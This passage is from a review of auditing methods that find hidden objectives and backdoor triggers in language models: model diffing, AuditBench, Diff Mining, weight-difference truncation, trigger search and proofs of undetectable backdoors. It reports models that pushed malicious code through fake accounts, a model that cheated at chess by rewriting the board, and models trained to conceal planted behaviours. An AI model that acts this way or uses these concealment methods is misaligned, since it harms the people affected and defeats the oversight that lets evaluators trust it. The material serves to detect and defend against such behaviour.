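In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a different method, missed the same trait, and investigated why. They confirmed that the model showed the trait when asked the wedding question. But of their 1,000 prompts from real users, only 57 seemed likely to reveal an assumption about gender. They collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

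The answers were also hard to judge. Two travel guides advised readers to dress modestly, "especially for women", in almost the same words, but a judge model decided that only one of them assumed a female reader. Both explanations can be true, because the trait seldom appeared in answers to ordinary prompts and the side effects appeared in many.

### Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

Kempf and colleagues gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. A program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group in one sentence, such as "gives shorter answers". The program discarded a group if less than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model.

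A judge model then tested each summary on 500 new prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers calculated two figures:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it appears more strongly in the predicted model / prompts where it appears.

It matters for safety to report how often a behaviour appears separately from how often it points to the right model. Suppose one behaviour appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model, while another appears on every prompt but is right only 55% of the time. Subtracting the wrong predictions from the right ones gives both behaviours a score of 10%, although the first is rare but reliable and the second is barely better than guessing.

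This approach worked on a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that researchers had trained on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave more broadly. It detected that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The finding was 100% accurate, but the behavior appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). The two models differed much more often in the length of their answers, which averaged 68 tokens for the altered model and 496 for the original.

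The researchers also tested a method that passes the answers through a third model and compares which of that model's internal features they activate. It was about as accurate as the first method, but its results tended to be about smaller details. For example, the first method showed that a newer version of Gemini used more tables, while this one showed that it used more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up tables.

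A fixed set of prompts makes the comparison fair and easy to repeat, but it may miss rare differences. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. If an agent comes across a hint of a difference, it can follow up by writing more prompts on the same topic.

Fixed prompts also make it cheap to compare many models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used them on 44 models and found that models from different developers differed in how firmly they kept their positions when challenged. It also found that what AI agents did sometimes differed from what they said. However, it tested each trait with a single wording, and changing one word altered some results a lot. Published prompts may also end up in the training data of later models.

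### Finding groups of prompts without a written description

The methods so far depend on a language model to notice and describe a difference. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, find groups of prompts that divide two models by calculation alone. Their program turns every prompt and every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures the similarity of two prompt–answer pairs as

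k(t, t′) × k(x, x′),

where t and t′ are the prompts, x and x′ are the answers, and k is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two pairs therefore count as similar only if both their prompts and their answers are similar. Two questions about actors with a similarity of 0.9 and answers with a similarity of 0.1, for instance, give only 0.09.

For each model, the program summarises these pairs in a covariance matrix C, a table that records which features of prompts and answers occur together. It then calculates

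Λ = C_A − ηC_B,

where η sets how much weight model B gets. The eigenvectors of Λ with the largest positive eigenvalues point to combinations of prompts and answers that are much more common in model A than in model B. The researcher reads the prompts that contribute most to each one and decides what they have in common.

Lotfian and colleagues checked the method on differences they had created themselves. In one test, they generated both sets of answers with the same DeepSeek model but steered its answers differently on two of three topics. The program found two strong differences, which matched those topics.

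The researchers then compared Qwen 3 with Gemma 3 on 20,000 factual questions. One group of questions that divided the models was about actors, and Qwen answered many of them with "Morgan Freeman". Another was about US presidents, where Qwen often chose Franklin D. Roosevelt. When asked for the second president, Qwen named George Washington and Gemma correctly named John Adams. But when asked who played Kelly in *Saved by the Bell*, Qwen named Morgan Freeman and Gemma named Teri Hatcher. The right answer is Tiffani Thiessen, so this disagreement doesn't favour either model.

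The method can also detect a difference in how varied two models' answers are, which a single answer from each would not reveal. When the researchers repeatedly asked for the name of a celebrity, an American city or a fast car, Gemma 3 mostly gave one or two answers per topic, while Llama 3.2 gave a wider range.

An exact calculation took 15 minutes for 10,000 prompts, but an approximation took from 8 seconds to less than 3 minutes, depending on its precision. The main limitation is that the results can only reflect what the embeddings capture. If an embedding gives almost the same numbers to "take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol", the program may miss a dangerous disagreement.

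### A search that improves its own prompts

CompCon, a program for comparing models that turn text into images, comes closest to the searches for controversial stimuli, because it scores disagreement and uses the scores to guide its next prompts. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, describe a search with these steps:

1. Give both image models the same prompts, and have a model that can read images list things that appear more often in one model's pictures, such as flames.
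2. Measure how strongly each picture matches the word "flames", and sort the prompts into those that divide the models and those that don't.
3. Have a language model describe what the dividing prompts have in common.
4. Have it write 25 new prompts that fit the description but don't directly concern flames.
5. Generate the pictures and calculate the share of new prompts that divide the models.
6. Add the new prompts to the collection, revise the description, and repeat.

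A prompt counts as dividing the models if the first model's pictures match the word well enough and clearly better than the second model's do. In one experiment, the first model's match score had to exceed 0.2, and the gap between the two models' scores had to exceed 0.05. Scores of 0.27 and 0.18 would count, but 0.27 and 0.24 would not. At the end, the program keeps the description whose new prompts divided the models most often. Each round therefore tests whether a description predicts new disagreements rather than merely fitting the old prompts.

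Dunlap and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 known differences by secretly adding a feature to one of two prompts for the same image model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. CompCon averaged 0.60 for naming the feature, against 0.47 for the best alternative. For describing the prompts, it averaged 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five, so repeating the search helped only modestly.

In comparisons of real models, it found that PixArt tended to add flames to images for prompts about strong emotions and wet streets to bleak city scenes, while SDXL-Lightning did not. It also found a social bias, with Stable Diffusion 3.5 showing African American people far more often than Playground 2.5 did for prompts such as "A person who works as a podcaster".

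With GPT-4o, the search for features cost about 50 cents, and each round of refinement cost about 2 cents per feature. An evaluator could adapt the procedure to chatbots by having a judge model score how strongly each answer shows a behaviour, such as flattery. The evaluator would need several answers per prompt, because a single flattering answer may be due to chance.

### How many differences concern safety

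Most of the published differences between ordinary model versions concern style or ability. The table sorts the examples highlighted in the two model-diffing studies. Some could fit more than one column, and some of Kempf and colleagues' examples describe the same difference because two methods found it.

| Comparison | Style or format | Ability, accuracy or coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: three pairs of Gemini models | 4 | 3 | 2 |
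| Kempf and colleagues: two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Kempf and colleagues: Qwen trained on risky advice | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kempf and colleagues: Gemma trained to assume a female user | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The two safety differences between Gemini models concerned helplines and how readily a model refused. All six examples in Kempf and colleagues' comparison of Gemini versions were about presentation. For instance, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

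These counts don't show how many safety differences the models have. Ordinary prompts rarely give a model a chance to do something dangerous, whereas a preference for tables can show up in many answers. The stress test of specifications found far more conflicts about refusals and ethics because its requests set values against each other. But it contained relatively few truly dangerous requests in biology and chemistry, because the models asked to write them often refused.

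Automatic rankings can also place an important finding too low. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how interesting each difference would be, from 1 to 5. The finding that a model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67, while a wordier description of much the same behaviour scored 4.33. An evaluator looking for safety problems should therefore read the whole list, including findings that look like matters of style. In Google DeepMind's test, for example, the altered Gemma model gave shorter answers and also no longer warned people that it was an AI and could not give medical advice.

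## Searching for hidden objectives and rare triggers

Safety evaluators want to know whether comparing two models can reveal a hidden objective in one of them. Researchers test this on model organisms because they already know what is hidden in those models. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* treats the problem as a game. One team trains two similar networks that perform almost identically on harmless data, but one has also learned a harmful behaviour. A second team then tries to identify the harmful one.

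### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 language models built for tests of this kind. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

To plant a behaviour, they trained the model on one of two kinds of text:

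- **Transcripts:** 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour while the other half are ordinary.
- **Documents:** 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models described their behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to draw out these confessions, had a language model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The stronger version of this training, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

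Some of the behaviours, such as flattery or encouraging users to become emotionally attached, show up in many answers. Others appear only in a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when the conversation turns to policy.

Sheshadri and colleagues then had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model. Haiku chatted with the model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table shows some of the results.

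| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many varied raw texts | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words a helper model had supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from a copy of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

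In the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

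Tools that read or change a model's activations helped only with some models. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. Models trained on transcripts with the stronger concealment were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

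Ordinary chat rarely revealed that one model flatters Anthropic researchers. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another.

All of these tools examine one model on its own, while several other methods compare it with its base, the model before the extra training.

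### Diff Mining

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores before and after fine-tuning. For a text x and a possible next token v, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

A difference in logits can be large even if it never shows in an answer. Suppose a word has a probability of one in 100,000, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2 while the other logits stay the same. The word becomes about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Someone reading the model's answers would still almost never see it, but comparing the logits before and after fine-tuning would clearly show the increase.

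The method has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web pages and give the first 30 tokens of each to both models, which provides 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
3. Count how often each token appears on these lists.
4. Give the most frequent tokens to the evaluator.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a copy of a model from an earlier auditing game. Its makers had trained it on 52 invented claims about biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They had also trained it to exploit these supposed biases and to hide that it was doing so. One claim was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. In the original game, three of four human teams uncovered the hidden objective.

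Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "AI" was among the 100 listed tokens at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language named in one of the claims) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. If the 100 tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any given token would appear at only 0.1% of positions.

That comparison is too favorable, because ordinary words such as "for" and "in" also appeared at more than 7% of positions. "JavaScript", which Kocher and colleagues match to another claim, appeared at 7.8%, so its frequency alone doesn't distinguish it from noise. Kocher and colleagues could also spot matches more easily than an evaluator who had never seen the 52 claims.

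The method doesn't need optimised inputs, but the choice of text still matters. With multilingual text it produced colour words, which fit a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. With school mathematics problems it produced "odds", which fits a claim about how to write probabilities. The tokens also identify a topic but not the behaviour. If "chocolate" tops the list, someone still has to question the model to find out whether it recommends chocolate, avoids it or just tends to mention it.

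Diff Mining requires the base model, a shared tokeniser and access to the logits, but no weights or activations.

### Amplifying the difference

An evaluator can also use the differences in logits to change what the model writes. This is contrastive decoding, and a common form of it picks each next token using the scores

fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − reference logit),

where α sets the strength. Suppose a telling word has a probability of 0.1% in the fine-tuned model and 0.01% in the reference model, and the logits of all other words are the same in both. The fine-tuning has made the odds of this word ten times as high. With α = 2, the formula multiplies them by another 10², which raises its probability to about 9%. The word should then turn up after a dozen or so attempts instead of a thousand.

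*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests a version of this, called "adversarial decoding", on AuditBench. This method worked about as well as the paper's other method, weight-difference truncation, which did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents. It also worked when the researchers replaced the base model with a reference with a safety prompt.

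The amplification applies to whatever the model is writing, so the evaluator doesn't have to start from an input on which the two models visibly disagree. But the model must make the revealing words at least somewhat more likely in that context than the other model does. Kocher and colleagues also point out that if those words rank very low, amplifying the difference enough to produce them may make the text incoherent.

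### Truncating the weight difference

Weight-difference truncation requires the weights of both models. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives a set of matrices that contain everything the fine-tuning changed. Singular value decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the strongest first. Each part responds to one direction v in the layer's input by adding to one direction u in its output, and σ is its strength. The method keeps only the first part of every matrix, adds the result back to the base model and questions the new model.

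*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains why this might work. In an AuditBench model that the researchers examined, the first part was usually much stronger than the rest. They measured this with the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²,

which is 1 if there is only one part. Strengths of 10, 4 and 2, for instance, give 1.2. Most of the matrices had values between 1 and 2. The researchers suggest that the first part holds the planted behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training to conceal it, so that removing the weaker parts leaves a model that will talk. They stress that they have not confirmed this.

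They asked each truncated model the same 15 general questions, one of which invited it to imagine a private confession box for language models. Before truncation, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers replied that it sometimes hedged too much. After truncation, it replied that it might be too agreeable with people with certain professional affiliations.

GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses. It succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but for 18% to 38% of those trained on transcripts. These rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues used a different investigator. The gap probably has much to do with how well the models can describe themselves. Truncation can at best undo the effect of concealment training, and before that training, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained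 on transcripts 10.5%.

The method also did worst on behaviours that depend on context. On the model with 52 invented claims, keeping one part revealed nothing, while keeping three revealed three of the claims and pointed to reward models as their common theme.

Truncation therefore works with general questions, but it relies on the model describing its own behaviour.

### Features found in only one model

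Unlike the methods above, crosscoders don't need a fine-tuned model and its base, or even a suitable reference. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained theirs on an equal mix of ordinary web pages and chatbot conversations, so they found the political features in Qwen and Llama without searching for inputs on which the models disagree. In another comparison, the method revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted material.

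Nobody had planted these differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had no list to show them what the crosscoder missed. They therefore also tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their crosscoder found more of those 102 concepts than the standard design did, but it also produced more false positives. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in safety work, where missing a real difference is usually worse than checking a false one.

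### How far ordinary text goes

If ordinary text reveals traces of a hidden objective, an evaluator may not need optimised pairs. Diff Mining and crosscoders need only web pages or conversations, and truncation needs only a few general questions. When a fine-tuned model's base is available, it makes sense to try these methods first, because a search for controversial prompts needs more computation and starts with no information about the hidden objective's topic.

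The test models probably make this search look easier than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a harmful tendency that arose during long and varied training might leave a more diffuse trace. Kocher and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data to make their test more realistic. This weakened the signal, but their method still beat the best earlier one at every mixture they tried. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, Google DeepMind's study of agents that question two models, shows that test models can also be difficult, since the agents found real side effects of fine-tuning but missed the planted trait.

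Optimised prompts could still be useful as a second step. For example, once "chocolate" has appeared on the list, an evaluator could search recipe requests for the ones on which the two models disagree most, and so learn what the model does with chocolate and when.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

A hidden behaviour is hardest to find if it appears only after a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction p of ordinary prompts. The probability that n random prompts all miss it is

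(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a trigger appears in one prompt per million, a test of 100,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time (e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905).

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 100,000 random prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 3 million |
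| 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 3 billion |

A trigger that rarely appears in testing may still come up often in use. If a service answers 100 million prompts a day, a trigger in one prompt per million will come up about 100 times daily. The table also assumes that someone notices the behaviour as soon as it appears. A model that inserts a subtle flaw into a program could pass even if the test included the trigger.

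These figures apply only to triggers that ordinary users might type by accident. If an attacker planted a trigger that nobody else would type, p is practically zero and no number of random prompts will help.

### Naming the behaviour without the trigger

Even when testing can't find the trigger, the behaviour it sets off may leave a trace in the model's weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what fine-tuning had done to them. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a trigger. One version brought up American basketball whenever the prompt began with a code number starting with 432.

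The researchers used 4,660 of these versions to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could add to any version. The adapter was meant to make the model answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly without seeing the trigger. They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 versions and graded each answer from 1 to 5 by how close it was to the truth.

For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the same question was asked without it. The grade was still 4.66 when the topics were hidden behind a different kind of trigger, an invisible character at the start of the prompt. This method needs one fixed question and no search for inputs, but it does need thousands of training examples similar to the cases it will be tested on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on versions of the model trained on news stories.

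Goel and colleagues then trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic. The adapters gave no correct answers in 100 tests for each of five models, which is no better than guessing. The triggers were three random digits, so random guesses would average 0.5 correct answers across the 500 tests, and would all be wrong about 61% of the time.

The researchers suggest a reason, which they call partly speculative. A model can name the topic by setting off some form of the behaviour it already has, but to name the trigger it would have to run its own trigger detector backwards. The result shows only that this method could not read the trigger from the weights. There are just 1,000 three-digit codes, so an evaluator who knew the format could have found the triggers by trying them all.

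A newer paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), argues more hopefully that a trigger can be read from the weights. Its example is a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestions after a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger". The failure of one kind of adapter on random digits therefore doesn't prove that weights never reveal a trigger.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, get around the trigger in another way. They test how easily a model learns to show a suspected behaviour openly. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

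1. Write a few hundred examples of the behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model and a control model on them, but adjust only a small random share of the trainable weights.
3. Measure how strongly each model then shows the behaviour on new prompts.

A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. Training can't distinguish this model from one without the behaviour if the evaluator adjusts too few weights, because neither learns it, or too many, because both learn it equally well. To compare results across models and behaviours, Kane and colleagues divide the score after limited training by the score after training all the trainable weights.

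They tried this on five models that misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard prompting attacks drew out the behaviour no more often from these models than from harmless controls. After fine-tuning with 5% of the weights, each of the five showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did.

The method also gave results on a model without a planted secret. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, the model recovered 64% of the full effect for pretending to run code and none for the other two behaviours. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with controls, because some behaviours may be easier to learn than others.

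The evaluator has to guess the behaviour in advance, but the guess can be rough. On seven AuditBench models, examples of a related behaviour were enough to separate each model from its base. Kane and colleagues chose those seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly. They have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

### When a guided search can find the trigger

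A search for the trigger itself can do far better than random testing if a partly correct guess has some effect. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a model that misclassified film reviews containing the phrase "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked 99.23% of the time, and "seriously" alone worked 20.94% of the time. If the second rate is above the model's ordinary error rate, a search program can keep "seriously" and look for the other words.

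A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases. If each correct word noticeably raises the success rate, a program can find the words one at a time in at most 3 × 30,000 = 90,000 attempts, although it must test each attempt on several prompts to measure the rate. With access to the model's weights, it can also use gradients to predict which replacements are promising.

Such searches work unevenly. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several search methods on small models. Some methods found a single-token trigger in some models but not in others, and the methods differed most on the trigger "tell me seriously". In *Patronus* (2025), longer searches found more of the real triggers, and single-token triggers were easier to find than whole-word triggers.

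The search may also find a different trigger from the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off the harmful answers. This often helps an evaluator, because there is more than one trigger to find and any working trigger proves that the behaviour exists.

A guided search needs something to maximise, so the evaluator must usually know or guess the behaviour first. The methods that identify a behaviour without its trigger could help with this. Another approach avoids the need to know the behaviour by looking for traces of the training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make the model reproduce memorised training examples, then looks for recurring phrases that might be triggers. It reconstructed a working trigger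 for most, but not all, of the six models that had learned to write insecure code.

The scanner depends on the model producing such examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. The paper's detection score ranked that text second, and a score unrelated to the trigger would rank it at least that high only 0.4% of the time. But the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers or sums, and the second was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have set off the behaviour.

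### When the trigger works like a password

A guided search fails if every wrong guess produces the same ordinary answer. A login page, for example, shows the same error even if the first four letters of the password are right. Goel and colleagues compare finding a trigger to finding an input that makes a program output "yes", when the program does so only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored code. Someone reading the program can easily see that it can output "yes", but not which input would make it do so.

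A password of 12 random lower-case letters has 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, possibilities. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 3,000 years. A second model for comparison doesn't shorten the search, because the two models agree on every wrong guess.

Real triggers lie between these extremes. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) reports that researchers have trained models to stop responding to near misses while still responding to the exact trigger, which removes much of the signal that a search would use.

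An evaluator who can't find a trigger may still notice when someone uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites controlled tests in which simple classifiers that read a model's activations separated imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, without having seen the trigger. These classifiers may fail on a model trained to evade them. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports similar success by checking whether activations line up with the strongest directions of the weight difference. These methods protect a model in use, but they don't reveal the trigger beforehand.

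### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a model's output, and a test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a key that shows how to change a few minor details of any application so that the program approves it. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the program on past applications.

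They prove that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, someone who can query both the original and the altered version cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. Every input has a close neighbour that is a controversial stimulus for the two models, but no efficient search will find one. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help, because the observer still can't make a new one.

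This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. It applies to an observer who sees only the model's outputs, not its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the guarantee to observers who have all the weights and training data, but only for particular kinds of simple network. This stronger result assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

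In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result for one class of deeper networks. Even an observer with all the weights and unlimited computing power could hardly do better than chance at telling a network with a backdoor from one without. The proof requires the first layer to be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers not to magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range.

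This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, much like a metamer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair efficiently. These pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this type, where nobody holds the key. An evaluator who searches for them and finds none has therefore learned very little about whether they exist.

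The theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They don't show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or suggest that ordinary training would produce one by accident. Bogdanov and colleagues mention earlier work that applies to some language models, but it relies on cryptographic tools that are far too slow for practical use, and even its models without backdoors have to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

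Some defences don't depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, including its random choices. They also consider adding random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change to the input the backdoor relies on. But a trainer who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor either.

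## Deciding what a disagreement shows about a model's objective

When a search finds inputs on which two models disagree, the evaluator still has to work out why. The models may have different objectives, or they may differ only in writing style or arithmetic ability.

Suppose a developer has updated an assistant, and an evaluator suspects that the new version aims to please users at the expense of accuracy. The evaluator writes requests for feedback on work that contains a mistake, sends each request to both versions many times, and records how often each version points out the mistake. A controversial pair is two requests that the versions rank in opposite orders by this rate. For example, the old version might point out the mistake in a budget from a proud author more often than the one in an unsigned spreadsheet, while the new version does the reverse.

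### Ruling out other explanations

The table lists six other explanations for such a conflict, with a test for each.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Retrain each version several times and compare the copies on the same pairs | Copies of one version disagree about as often as the two versions do |
| Style | Record only whether an answer identifies the mistake, whatever its tone or length | The conflict disappears |
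| Capability | Ask each version, in a neutral setting, whether the work contains a mistake | One version misses the mistake there too |
| Tokenisation | Change the spacing and number formats without changing the meaning | The conflict comes and goes with the formatting |
| Elicitation | Ask in several ways, including one that lets the model decline to choose | The conflict appears with only one way of asking |
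| Unfamiliar input | Put the same mistake into ordinary requests | The conflict disappears |

It is easy to confuse a model's capability with its intent. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss a study of language models that played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may simply be bad ones.

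Tokenisation matters only if the models split text differently, so the evaluator can usually skip that test for a model and its fine-tuned descendant.

How a question is asked can change the result a great deal. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values for each of 24 language models, once by asking the model directly which of two values it preferred and once by observing its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one option every time, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer the direct questions with "equal preference" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because this removed weak preferences from the ranking. When the models could also give such answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they often declined to choose. If two models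 disagree only when forced to choose, their picks may therefore be nearly random.

An optimised input may also be unlike anything in either model's training data, so two models with the same objective may still disagree on it. Similarly, two drivers who both want to drive safely may do opposite things when they see an unfamiliar road sign.

Models may also disagree because one recognises that it is being tested, which can be hard to separate from other causes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5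 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident by replaying it in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were simulated. But it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

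### Sixteen conflicts in twenty pairs

Suppose the evaluator has ruled out every alternative explanation except the random start. The evaluator optimised 20 pairs to make one trained copy of each version disagree, so counting disagreements between those copies would prove nothing. Instead, the evaluator trains new copies with the same recipes from new random starts and counts only the disagreements between them.

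New copies with the same training objective disagree on 30% of the pairs. New copies of the old and new versions disagree on 16 of the 20. If the difference between the versions were only retraining noise, about six disagreements would be typical. If the pairs are independent, the probability of 16 or more is

Σ (k = 16 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000056,

or about 6 in a million. C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 pairs produce a disagreement.

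This figure depends on the 20 stimulus pairs being independent and on the 30% rate. A search often returns to the same weakness, so the 20 pairs might be five ideas with four variants each. If the variants of an idea always give the same result, the evaluator has observed four disagreements in five. The 30% is also an estimate, and it may be an average of very different rates. For example, three copies with the same objective form three pairs of models, which might disagree on 10%, 20% and 60% of the inputs.

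| Assumption | Chance of a result at least this extreme |
|---|---|
| Independent pairs, noise rate of 30% | 0.0006% |
| Independent pairs, noise rate of 50% | 0.6% |
| Five groups of four variants, noise rate of 30% | 3% |
| Independent pairs, noise rate of 60%, as in the most discordant copies | 5% |

If the first row's assumptions hold, retraining noise is not a credible explanation, and the change in the training recipe made a difference. But the result doesn't identify either version's objective. The new version might seek approval, or it might just have developed a habit of praising people's work.

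### Testing rival objectives

The evaluator has to state at least two rival objectives and find situations where they predict opposite behaviour. These situations should involve new kinds of input, because anyone who has studied the 20 pairs can think of an objective that fits them. The evaluator should write down the predictions before running the test.

Here the rivals are accuracy and approval, and the table adds the habit of praise as a simpler alternative.

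| New request | Aims at accuracy | Aims at approval | Has a habit of praising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is proud of a calculation that is wrong | Points out the mistake | Praises the calculation | Praises the calculation |
| The user hopes to find a mistake in a rival's calculation, which is correct | Reports no mistake | Reports a mistake | Praises the calculation |

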